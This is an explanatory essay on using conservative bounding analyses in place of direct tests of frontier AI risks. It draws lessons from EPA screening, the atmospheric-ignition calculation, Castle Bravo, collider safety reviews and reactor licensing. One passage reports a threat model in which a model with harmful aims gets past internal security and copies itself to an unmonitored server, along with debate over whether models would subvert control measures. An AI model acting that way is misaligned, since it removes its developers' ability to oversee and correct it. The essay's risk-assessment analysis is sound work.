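# Bounding analyses in place of direct tests of frontier AI risks

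## What is a bounding analysis, and when would one replace a test?

A bounding analysis is an argument that a risk is no larger than some stated amount, using assumptions that err towards overstating the risk. Regulators of toxic chemicals use such arguments to decide which sources of pollution they can ignore. AI developers sometimes have nothing to test, which gives them a further reason to want such arguments.

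A bounding analysis is an attempt to show in advance that, even on pessimistic assumptions, a new AI model will fall short of a dangerous level of capability. Suppose a company's current model can find simple flaws in software, and the company plans to train a new one over the coming months. Before it starts, it wants to know whether the new model could find and exploit serious, unreported flaws in code that banks and hospitals run. Normally it would run a capability evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do, but the new model does not exist yet. The company could start training anyway and test later, or it could try a bounding analysis now.

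### The basic terms

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) offers an illustrative limit for the most capable general-purpose systems: a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Nobody can measure a probability that small by running a model and counting disasters, so developers write down a threat model, a described path from the AI system to a specific harm, with the actors and steps involved. For example, a criminal with modest skills might give the model the source code of a common program, have it find a flaw and write an attack, and then use the attack on a hospital. The developer then sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its policy (or a law) requires stronger safeguards. This lets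 the developer assess whether the model can do the middle steps instead of directly measuring the probability of deaths.

An upper bound is a value that the analyst claims the true quantity does not exceed, and a lower bound is one it does not fall below. Tests readily supply lower bounds. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a model that completes a task can certainly do at least that much. A failed task shows far less, since the model might have succeeded with better prompting or tools. Claiming that a model is safe because it lacks an ability therefore requires an upper bound on that ability, which is harder to get.

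Analysts reach the bound by making conservative assumptions. An assumption is conservative if being wrong about it would make the estimated risk too high rather than too low. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives an example in its *Guidelines for Exposure Assessment* (1992). An assessor who does not know how long people spend at home, in contact with some chemical, can assume that they stay there 24 hours a day. The assessor must present the resulting contact time as an upper limit, never as a best estimate.

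Developers can set out their full reasoning in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument for its safety is convincing.

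### One quantity, four values

People often confuse an upper bound with other figures that sound equally cautious. One example, with invented figures, is the new model's time horizon on hacking tasks. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The current model's time horizon is four hours, and the company has set its threshold at 40 hours.

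| Kind of value | Figure for the new model | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 10 hours | A true value far from 10, in either direction |
| Forecast | An 80% chance of 6 to 18 hours when training ends in March | Over many such forecasts, true values that miss the range much more often than one time in five |
| Worst-case scenario | 28 hours, if training goes unusually well and outsiders then build better tools for the model | A different result in those same circumstances |
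| Bounding analysis | No more than 32 hours | A true value above 32 |

Suppose the model turns out to have a time horizon of nine hours. The best estimate of 10 was close. The bound of 32 was more than three times the actual value, but it was still correct, because it meant only that the value would not exceed 32. The company could also act on the bound, which was below 40 with a safety margin of eight hours. With only the best estimate, the company could not have known whether to rule out 45.

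Worst-case scenarios are the closest thing to a bounding analysis. EPA classes the worst-case scenarios in most health risk assessments as a kind of bounding estimate. That is reasonable where the assessor can list everything that drives exposure up. The AI scenario in the table includes two things that might go badly. If cheap further training after release could make the outcome worse, 28 hours is not a bound. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can make a complete list for AI models, because the models learn so differently from people that their abilities may surprise the evaluators.

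An analyst can turn a forecast into a bound by taking a value far enough out in the tail of its distribution. For a population of 100 people, EPA suggests treating simulated exposures above the 1-in-500 or 1-in-1,000 level as bounding estimates. The weakness of this method is that data are scarcest in the tail.

### What a bounding estimate can and cannot decide

EPA wrote its guidelines for assessors who face many possible routes from a chemical to a population, such as drinking water, indoor air and soil that children swallow. Studying every route in detail would waste effort, because many contribute very little. The assessor therefore starts with a bounding estimate, which EPA defines as an estimate above the exposure, dose or risk of the most exposed person in the population. To get one, the assessor picks values for the terms of the dose equation that together give a result higher than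 any real person's. If even that result is trivial, the assessor drops the route.

In a hypothetical case, tap water contains at most 0.002 milligrams of a solvent per litre. The analysis assumes a person who weighs only 50 kilograms and drinks four litres a day for life. Their daily dose is at most 0.002 × 4 ÷ 50, or 0.00016 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. If the level of concern is 0.01 milligrams per kilogram per day, the dose is about 60 times lower, so nobody needs to survey how much water people really drink.

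Now suppose the limit on the concentration is 0.5 milligrams per litre. The same calculation gives 0.04, four times the level of concern. This doesn't show that the water is dangerous, because most people drink less and weigh more than the calculation assumes, and the real concentration may be well below the limit. According to EPA, a bounding estimate can eliminate a route from further study, but it cannot show that a route is significant or serve as an estimate of actual exposure. To go further, the assessor has to collect data.

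Let *x* be the true value, *B* the bound and *T* the level of concern. If *x* ≤ *B* and *B* < *T*, then *x* < *T*. If *B* ≥ *T*, the bound does not show whether *x* is below *T*.

EPA updated and retitled the document in 2019, and EPA's *Guidelines for Human Exposure Assessment* (2019) still include a section on screening-level analyses.

Every use of bounding analysis for AI is one-sided in the same way. A bound below the capability threshold can justify going ahead, but a bound above it does not prove danger, and a developer who gets one must look for better evidence or add stronger safeguards. The assumptions therefore need to err on the side of caution. One optimistic assumption among nine cautious ones can be enough to invalidate the bound, and a reader who sees only the final figure cannot tell that this has happened.

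A bounding analysis can also be too cautious. EPA notes that multiplying several conservative assumptions gives a result more conservative than any one of them, and that the result can be unrealistic. In the tap water example, this leads to a survey that wasn't strictly needed. At an AI company, it may delay a training run, which gives whoever does the calculation a reason to make the assumptions less conservative.

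EPA's procedure has two checks against dismissing a risk too quickly. Before assessors drop anything from the assessment, they must agree on the level of concern with risk managers and, in some cases, with the local community. Exposure routes that particularly worry the public normally stay in the assessment even when the bound is low. An AI developer that writes its own capability thresholds and then argues that its model falls below them has neither check unless it chooses to add one.

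### Three situations that call for a substitute

The clearest case is the one in the opening example, where the system does not exist yet. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators can interact with an existing model but have to infer the abilities of a future one from the models they already have. Chemical assessors face the same limit when they assess a future use of a site. Buhl and colleagues report that in some other industries, developers write the safety case before they build the system and revise it throughout the system's life. They suggest that AI developers could use a safety case to decide whether to begin a training run.

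A test may also be too dangerous to run, or illegal. The last steps of a threat model matter most, but evaluators cannot test them directly. To see whether a model helps an attacker, they cannot break into a working hospital network without permission or have volunteers make a biological weapon. They test harmless stand-ins instead, and then have to argue that the results carry over to the real thing. A bounding analysis can avoid the need for that argument. Evaluators assume the attacker always succeeds at the untestable step, then check whether the remaining steps keep the risk low enough.

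With AI, the danger might begin before any test could. Barnett and Thiergart argue that merely training a powerful model that has harmful aims, and using it inside the company, could lead to loss of control, for example if the model got past internal security and transferred itself to an unmonitored server. If they are right, a test after training comes too late to prevent exposure to this risk. But AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported wide disagreement among researchers in 2024 about whether sufficiently capable models would try to subvert the measures meant to control them.

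In other cases, the model exists and is safe to test, but the results leave the question open. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example from red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. They make 520 attempts, and the model produces nothing harmful. The question is whether it produces harmful output once in 1,000 attempts or once in 2,000. A model with the higher rate would produce nothing harmful in 520 independent attempts about 59% of the time, and a model with the lower rate about 77% of the time. The result therefore favours the lower rate by odds of only 1.3 to 1. Even a single harmful output would have favoured the higher rate by only about 1.5 to 1. By the same arithmetic, reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the lower rate would take nearly 6,000 attempts with no harmful output.

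The 520 attempts are still strong evidence against a misbehavior rate as high as 1 in 100, provided the testers' attacks resemble those of real users. A model with that rate would have only about a 0.5% chance of getting through all of them without misbehaving. Whether the available tests can settle the question depends on the threshold.

When tests cannot rule out the worse of the possible rates, the analyst can assume it and ask whether the resulting harm would be tolerable. EPA allows a similar approach in chemical screening, where instruments can miss small traces. When a laboratory reports "not detected", the assessor can treat every such sample as if it contained the smallest amount the method can reliably quantify. If the total still raises no concern, the screening is finished. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the chemical may not be there at all.

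### Replacing a test, or choosing which tests to skip

In full substitution, the decision rests on the bound and nobody tests the system for that risk. A decision to start training is the clear example, although the bound may replace the test only until the model exists. In partial substitution, assessors use the bound to decide which tests are worth running. EPA's practice is partial substitution. Its assessors use bounds to rule out some routes and study others with real data, and EPA warns against presenting the two kinds of result as equally sophisticated.

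Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply a similar screen to AI in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. They start from European Union law, which requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks but forbids regulators from imposing a heavier burden than the purpose needs. They propose running cheap tests first and moving to expensive ones only if the results are inconclusive or suggest higher risk.

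One case study, about a malicious user who looks for unknown flaws in open-source software, compares three evaluations. HonestCyberEval is cheap and points the model to the segments of code that contain the planted flaws. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work but requires setting up several systems. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to be the most expensive to run. Success on HonestCyberEval is only a weak sign of risk, because the model is shown where to look. But a model that clearly fails even with that hint is unlikely to succeed without it, so a regulator might excuse it from the more demanding tests.

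HonestCyberEval is a test, but the reasoning from it becomes a bounding argument when we add the assumption that the real task is at least as hard as the easy one. That assumption is plausible when the only difference is that the real task lacks the hint. It is less plausible if real attackers use tools or further training that the evaluators did not try.

Developers can also skip tests on later versions of a model. In a safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows in advance for a year of expected gains from better prompting and tools, and for additional training that uses about a tenth of the original computation. Beyond those limits, the developer must prepare a new safety case. Such limits are called validity conditions, which are stated facts about the model or its setting that must stay true for the bound to hold.

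A bounding argument must be much stronger to replace testing entirely than to replace a single test. If a bound wrongly excuses a model from one test, another test may still expose the error. But if a developer begins training based on a bound alone, no test can expose the error until there is a model to examine.

### What AI writers call it

The phrase "bounding analysis" is rare in writing about AI. Buhl and colleagues use "inability argument", a term from earlier work, for the claim that a system is safe enough because it lacks the ability to cause the harm. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in a post that this was probably the cleanest argument available for the models of 2024, and discussed whether a developer can "rule out" a capability. In the same post, it said the conclusion of a safety case would ideally be "a bound on the probability of catastrophe", but it gave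 no probabilities because the evidence for them did not yet exist. Similar reasoning can appear under the name "worst-case estimate" or in a risk report, which is a developer's published assessment of the risk from its models.

Arguments with these labels do not always set a bound. A safety case may rest on the claim that safeguards will hold, or that the model would not use its abilities for harm, and neither claim requires a ceiling on what the model can do. An inability argument based on a model failing a test also needs a reason to think the test would have revealed the ability. In 2024, AISI judged that arguments from capability evaluations were enough for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because models then lacked the necessary abilities. It added that much more capable models might require different arguments and evidence.

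## What have bounding analyses achieved, and missed, in other dangerous technologies?

Physicists, reactor engineers and epidemiologists have had to set upper limits on dangers they could not test. Most of their conclusions have held up, but the arguments behind them have held up less well. For example, physicists still think particle colliders are safe, but they have twice replaced the argument about black holes. The planners of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which hurt people, relied on a prediction when they needed an upper bound.

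### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released could then heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction around the world. Nobody could test this safely, because if the reaction had spread, it would have killed everyone.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the calculation at Los Alamos in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (report LA-602, 1946). For each temperature, they compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen produces energy with the rate at which the hot air loses it, mainly as radiation from its electrons. The reaction can spread only if production exceeds loss. The ignition point would be the temperature at which the two rates are equal, and they found no such temperature.

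Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the authors assumed a cross section (the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another) from the top of the plausible range. They used two barns, roughly the full geometric size of the nuclei. Measured cross sections for nitrogen's reactions with neutrons and alpha particles peaked at about an eighth of a barn. They also assumed that every reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) and that all this energy heats the air where it is released. They wrote that "the policy should be adopted of exaggerating the dangers".

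The report's safety factor is the ratio of energy lost to energy produced. It stays above 1 throughout but shrinks as the air gets hotter, falling to about 1.6 just beyond a temperature of 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees. The report calls this disquieting. Its abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, adds that only bombs with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far bigger than any then under consideration, could heat the air that much. Even then, the electrons would lose extra energy to light, which would stop the reaction.

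A factor of 1.6 would be a small margin if the inputs were best estimates, but the production rate is proportional to a cross section that the authors deliberately set high. If the true value were an eighth of a barn, the factor would be 16 times larger, or about 26. The margin in a bounding analysis is therefore partly in the final number and partly in the assumptions, so a reader needs both to judge it.

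The report acknowledged a "distant probability" that the air might burn in a more complicated way than the one it modelled. It called further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. It gave no probability of disaster, but one circulated anyway. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) recounts a 1959 interview in which Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could find no basis for the figure in the report. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told him through an intermediary that Compton had made it up and that it was far too large.

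The conclusion has held. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. They calculated that igniting the oceans would require 20 times more deuterium in the water and a bomb of 20 million megatons. However, the 1946 report came a year after the first nuclear test, and it may not match the reasoning people relied on before the test. The hundreds of atmospheric tests since then provide little evidence about the safety factor of 1.6, because no bomb has heated a large volume of air to anywhere near 10 MeV.

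### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but it produced 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and exposed islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to radiation.

The bomb used a new solid fuel, lithium deuteride, and nobody could measure its full yield without exploding it. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, about 40% of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6 and most of the rest was lithium-7. Lithium-6 produces tritium, a fusion fuel, when a neutron strikes it. The designers treated lithium-7 as inert, but fast neutrons also split it and release tritium, which made the explosion much larger.

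The 6 megatons were a best estimate, not an upper limit. The designers' range was 4 to 8 megatons, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive, an unofficial reference site, so the bomb produced nearly twice the supposed maximum. A range like this covers only the uncertainties that its makers have thought of, and the designers had not considered the effect of lithium-7.

Bravo's designers assumed that lithium-7 would contribute nothing to the yield. A bounding analysis would have assumed that it reacts as readily as lithium-6. Dividing the predicted 6 megatons by 0.4, the fraction of the lithium that was lithium-6, gives 15 megatons. This exactly matches the actual yield partly by luck, since yield does not rise in simple proportion to fuel, but even this crude calculation would have justified a much larger exclusion zone. Los Alamos had used the right approach eight years earlier, when Konopinski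 and his colleagues set the rate of an unmeasured reaction near its maximum.

Treating lithium-7 as inert was the cautious choice for checking that the bomb would not fizzle, because the yield estimate then excluded fuel that might not burn. But an officer deciding which islands to evacuate should count all the fuel. An assumption is conservative only with respect to a particular harm, so an estimate made for one decision can be dangerously optimistic when reused for another.

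### Particle colliders

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, shortly before it was due to start, a letter in *Scientific American* asked whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but he mentioned another possibility, the strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter with many strange quarks, which might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. He called such a disaster "not plausible". The press took up the question anyway, and within weeks the laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report (Johnson 2009, *The Black Hole Case*). The panel finished by the end of September and saw no reason to delay the collider, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

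The panel could not test the collider's safety by running it. But cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions for billions of years. If such collisions could destroy planets or stars, astronomers should see the results.

This natural experiment works best for the fear that a collision could tip empty space into a different state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. In a revised version of the panel's report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues estimate that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions between iron nuclei have occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Dividing the second number by the first caps the risk at 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Heavy nuclei like gold are much rarer in cosmic rays, so the cap for gold is higher,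 at 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

The risk from strangelets is harder to bound. Jaffe and colleagues list four conditions for a disaster: strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it must last long enough to do harm, its stable form must carry a negative charge, and the collider must be able to make it. They considered each condition unlikely on theoretical grounds. For evidence that did not depend on the theory, they used the Moon, whose bare surface contains iron.

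Let *N* be the number of similar collisions on the Moon so far, and *s* the chance that a strangelet survives there relative to its chance at RHIC. If each collision made a dangerous strangelet with probability *p*, about *N* × *s* × *p* of them would have survived on the Moon. The Moon still exists, so this product cannot be much more than 1, and *p* is at most about 1 ÷ (*N* × *s*). Multiplying this limit by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives the bound. For iron striking iron at the energy of an older and weaker accelerator, *N* is 10²⁸ and Jaffe and colleagues set *s* at a cautious 10⁻⁶, which gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 50 billion. They repeated the calculation for collisions more like RHIC's own. The last column of the table multiplies each bound by a world population of six billion.

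| Collisions on the Moon | Bound on disaster over ten years of RHIC | Expected deaths if the true risk equalled the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 | The bound excludes nothing |

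The bound disappears as the natural experiment comes to resemble the real one. The reassuring figure in the first row depends on assuming that iron is about as good as gold for making strangelets, and that lower energies are, if anything, better. Jaffe and colleagues had good physical reasons for both assumptions, but the Moon's survival is not evidence for either, so the figure depends partly on theory.

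The lunar bound has another gap, because a strangelet made when a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon would fly onward and might break up in the soil, while RHIC's head-on collisions could leave one almost at rest. If strangelets form only at rest relative to the collision, the Moon provides no limit. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rujula and Ulrich Heinz therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some strangelets from those collisions would drift into newly forming stars and later make them explode. From the observed rate of stellar explosions, they derived a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸. That bound also fails if strangelets last long enough to do harm on Earth but decay before a star can form. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several ways the bounds could fail, some of them new, though none affected the theoretical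 case against strangelets.

Jaffe and colleagues considered such loopholes contrived, and saw them as a warning that anyone who may bend the laws of physics at will can defeat any worst-case bound. They are right that a bound needs some fixed assumptions. But natural experiments are appealing because they should protect us even if our theories are wrong, and needing such assumptions weakens that appeal.

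#### Kent's criticism and the replies

Adrian Kent, a physicist at the University of Cambridge, objected to physicists' claims about these bounds. In the first version of their paper, Jaffe and colleagues calculated bounds ten times weaker than those in the table and wrote that risks of up to about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent pointed out that no sane person would try to reassure the public with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth.

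Kent proposed converting each bound into expected deaths. Dar and his colleagues' bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸, multiplied by six billion people, comes to 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, and that under the usual principles of risk aversion, a gamble with the same expected toll is at least as bad. He did not claim that the collider would kill anyone, only that when a bound is the sole reassurance available, the risk has to be acceptable even if it is as high as the bound.

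The physicists had calculated a bound without agreeing on what EPA's screening procedure calls a level of concern. Kent derived one from British rules on nuclear waste, which allow at most a one in a million chance per year of killing about five people. Scaled up to the world's population, this gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. If future generations count as well, he put the limit at 10⁻²². Even the best lunar bound, spread over ten years, is 2,000 times the first limit.

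Kent also found a statistical weakness in the lunar bounds, which assume that the Moon would have suffered one dangerous strangelet on average. The Moon would then still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is not strong evidence against a risk at the bound. For 95% confidence, the expected number has to be three, which makes every bound three times weaker. This correction is small compared with the other uncertainties.

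Jaffe and colleagues removed the reassuring language. In their revised paper, they decline to say what risk would be acceptable and rely on the theoretical arguments, which they consider compelling on their own. De Rujula rejected Kent's method and told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Others suggested comparing the risk with that of human extinction from a large asteroid strike, which might have a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per year. Kent replied that an existing danger does not justify adding an avoidable one.

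Kent was right that the empirical bounds alone were not enough, a point effectively conceded in the revision. He left open whether the theory was enough, and he accepted that the true risk is zero if current theory is correct. He was troubled that, as he understood it, the government had approved RHIC partly because of the original claims. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to renew the approval or publicise the change. He wanted acceptable limits to be agreed well before any future experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate.

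#### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The black hole question returned with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine at the European laboratory CERN. In 1999, Wilczek had argued that accelerators of the time were too weak to make black holes. Theories with extra dimensions of space undermined this argument because they allowed gravity to be much stronger at short distances. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a CERN group answered in 2003 that any black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that physicists widely accept but have never observed in a black hole. A few theorists then questioned whether black holes always evaporate.

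Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, assumed that these black holes do not decay. They then faced the same problem as the lunar argument. Cosmic rays hit the Earth with more energy than the LHC can produce, but a black hole they made would be moving so fast that, if it had no electric charge, it could pass straight through the planet, while a slow one from the LHC might stay inside. So they looked instead at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes.

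They divided the possible theories by the distance at which gravity returns to its familiar strength. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs over a billion years old that astronomers can still see. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every case. In the most extreme theories, no white dwarf with about the mass of the Sun would survive more than a few thousand years.

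Giddings and Mangano made worst-case assumptions wherever they were uncertain, and worked out which direction was worst in each case, as Bravo's planners needed to do. They assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in stars, because a star's survival is weaker evidence of safety if black holes grow slowly inside it. They also assumed that the highest-energy cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei, despite growing evidence to the contrary, because a heavy nucleus spreads its energy over many particles and so makes fewer black holes.

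Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, drew the arguments together for CERN's safety assessment group. Unlike the 1999 panel, they could use data from RHIC, which had been running for eight years. RHIC's measurements fitted simple models of how particles form in hot collisions, and those models imply that the LHC is unlikely to produce strangelets, so the RHIC data could support the bound for the LHC.

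Four of the group's five members worked at CERN, including Mangano. Ellis later told *Physics World* that there had been no scientific motivation for the safety reviews and called them a "foregone conclusion", according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. Remarks like this damage trust, but they do not change the evidence from the ages of white dwarfs, which outsiders can check for themselves.

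Both colliders have run for years without harm, but this hardly tests the bounds, because we would expect the same result whether the risk were zero or 1 in 100,000. The 2008 argument deserves more confidence than the earlier ones because it holds even if they fail. Readers still have to allow for some chance that it is wrong, and Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a formula for doing so in 2010.

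### Reactor licensing

Engineers cannot break the main cooling pipe of a working nuclear power station to see whether the fuel melts, so American regulators prescribed a calculation instead. A 1974 rule, 10 CFR 50.46, sets limits that a reactor must meet after such a break. For example, the metal tubes around the fuel may not get hotter than 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) or oxidise through more than 17% of their thickness. An annex, Appendix K, tells companies how to do the calculation. They had to assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power when the pipe broke, and that the fuel then gave off 20% more heat from radioactive decay than the standard of the time predicted.

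These assumptions rest on physics and experiments, but the regulator chose how cautious to make them. A company that wants a licence cannot replace them with more convenient ones. In a bounding analysis, one danger is that the people who benefit from a low number also choose its inputs, and prescribing the assumptions removes that danger.

Over the next decade, researchers ran many experiments, including simulated pipe breaks in a small reactor built for the purpose in Idaho. The fuel stayed much cooler than the prescribed models predicted. The excess caution limited how much power some stations could produce. It could also mislead operators, because a model with deliberately wrong assumptions may get the sequence of an accident wrong.

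In 1988, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore began allowing companies to use a realistic model if they also quantify the uncertainty and show with high probability that the reactor stays within the limits. In its guidance, the commission suggests a probability of 95%. Companies may still use Appendix K instead.

One common way to get the 95% figure is to run the realistic model 59 times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from their ranges, and take the hottest result. The chance that all 59 runs fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so the hottest run is an upper bound on that percentile with 95% confidence. This method avoids stacking pessimistic assumptions, but it covers only the inputs that someone has listed as uncertain, which in 1954 would not have included lithium-7.

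No American power reactor has suffered the large pipe break that the rule was mainly written for. The worst accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, began with a much smaller leak through a stuck valve. The emergency cooling worked, but the operators misread the situation and cut it back, and about half of the core melted. The prescribed calculation allowed for a single equipment failure in the cooling system, but not for operators reducing the flow of water.

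In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five use firm guarantees against unacceptable events alongside probabilistic estimates of the wider range of risks. The American reactor rules are unusual in letting a company choose between two methods for the same limit.

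### Lung cancer with poorly known causes

Minh Ha-Duong, Elizabeth Casman and Granger Morgan took a different approach in *Bounding Poorly Characterized Risks* (2004). Smoking, radon gas and asbestos cause lung cancer, and researchers have studied their effects in detail. Many other pollutants may cause it too, but their effects are small and hard to measure, and nobody can deliberately expose people to find out. Separate estimates for each pollutant can add up to more lung cancer deaths than actually occur.

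The three authors started with the total from death records. They subtracted the deaths due to well-known causes, allowing for uncertainty, and used the remainder as a cap on deaths from all other causes. To get an upper bound on the remainder, they had to subtract a lower bound on deaths from the known causes, because subtracting a best estimate could make the cap too low.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people die of lung cancer, and that smoking accounts for at least 800 of the deaths and radon for at least 50. Without further evidence, the cap on deaths from other causes is 200, not 150, because radon is especially dangerous to smokers and all 50 radon deaths might already be among the 800. If studies show that smoking played no part in at least 20 of the radon deaths, the cap falls to 180. Ha-Duong and his colleagues had to work out such interactions as far as the data allowed,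 and they used a form of probability theory that works with ranges when the data don't justify single values.

The method needs no model of how a pollutant causes cancer, and it can expose an inflated estimate immediately. In the invented example, someone who blames diesel fumes alone for 300 deaths among people unaffected by smoking or radon must be wrong. But the cap is often loose, because a small uncertainty about smoking can be larger than the whole effect of a minor pollutant. The cap also covers only deaths that the known causes do not explain. If a pollutant harms only smokers, its victims may already be in the smoking total.

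No later event has tested this bound the way Bravo tested its designers' prediction. The bound is useful as a check on other estimates, and it depends on the records and the studies of the major causes.

### Which supports AI analysts have

The bound for the atmosphere rests mainly on physical law, the one for colliders on a natural experiment, the one for reactors on a prescribed model, and the one for lung cancer on a known total. AI analysts have parts of all four, but they often lack the parts they would need to bound the risk from a new AI model.

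Konopinski and his colleagues could use physical law because physicists already knew how hot air loses energy. Physics also limits AI systems, for example in how many calculations a chip can perform per second or how much data a cable can carry. But no known law predicts what a model will be able to do after a given amount of training. This is because, as Touzet and colleagues explain, an automatic process fits a model's internal structure to data, so developers have no complete blueprint from which to work out its behaviour. They can extend trends from earlier models, but this is closer to what Bravo's designers did than to a calculation from physical law.

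The collider argument relied on cosmic rays having already produced more energetic collisions than the machine would. A similar record exists for an AI model no more capable than those already in public use, because millions of people, including criminals, have had the chance to misuse the existing ones. But a frontier developer is trying to build a model that exceeds them all, so there is no such record for the abilities that matter most. Small differences can also matter a great deal. Developers would have to argue that earlier models had comparable tools and safeguards, much as physicists assessing RHIC had to argue that collisions of iron nuclei could stand in for collisions of gold.

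A prescribed model is the easiest of the four to imagine for AI, because regulators can write one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for developers to model systemic risks, as Touzet and colleagues note, but unlike Appendix K, it does not fix the assumptions and values that every developer must use. Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which regulators require developers to model risks, independent experts audit the results, and regulators compare them with limits set in advance. This system would address much of Kent's complaint, but it would not replace the experiments that showed how cautious Appendix K was. AI has no comparable body of results linking test scores to real-world harm.

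Known totals can help bound harms that already happen often. For example, losses from online fraud committed with AI can't exceed the losses from all online fraud, so a count by police and insurers sets an upper limit, to the extent that the count is complete. This limit could rule out some exaggerated claims about present models. It can't cap the harm from a model that nobody has used yet, because next year's total may be higher.

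## How is a bounding argument built and calculated?

Analysts divide the risk from a new AI model into parts and put an upper bound on each, because no physical law or natural experiment covers the whole risk. They state a claim and an acceptable level of risk, list the threat models, break each one into steps, and give every step a cautious value. Then they combine the values, compare the total with the acceptable level, and write down what must stay true for the result to hold. The arithmetic is simple, but the result can be wrong even when every value is cautious if analysts multiply probabilities that should not be multiplied together or leave out a scenario.

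In this invented example, a company wants to release a model that is good at writing software, but it worries that criminals will use the model to shut down essential services such as hospitals. All the figures are made up.

### The claim and the acceptable level

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) make such an argument for an imaginary AI assistant in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not cause large-scale harm above some threshold *T* in expectation, meaning on average over everything that might happen. *T* could be a number of deaths a year or a sum of money. It has to measure harm because, as Touzet and colleagues stress, a model's capability test score is an input to a risk calculation, not its result.

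The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) find that most AI developers' thresholds are qualitative. One example is "meaningful uplift", or extra help, to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. No calculation can show that a risk is below a threshold like this, because the threshold isn't a number.

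In the example, the company and its regulator agree on a limit of 0.5 shutdowns of essential services a year, on average, caused by criminals who use the model. They set this limit before anyone does the calculation, as Kent wanted physicists to do, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the answer.

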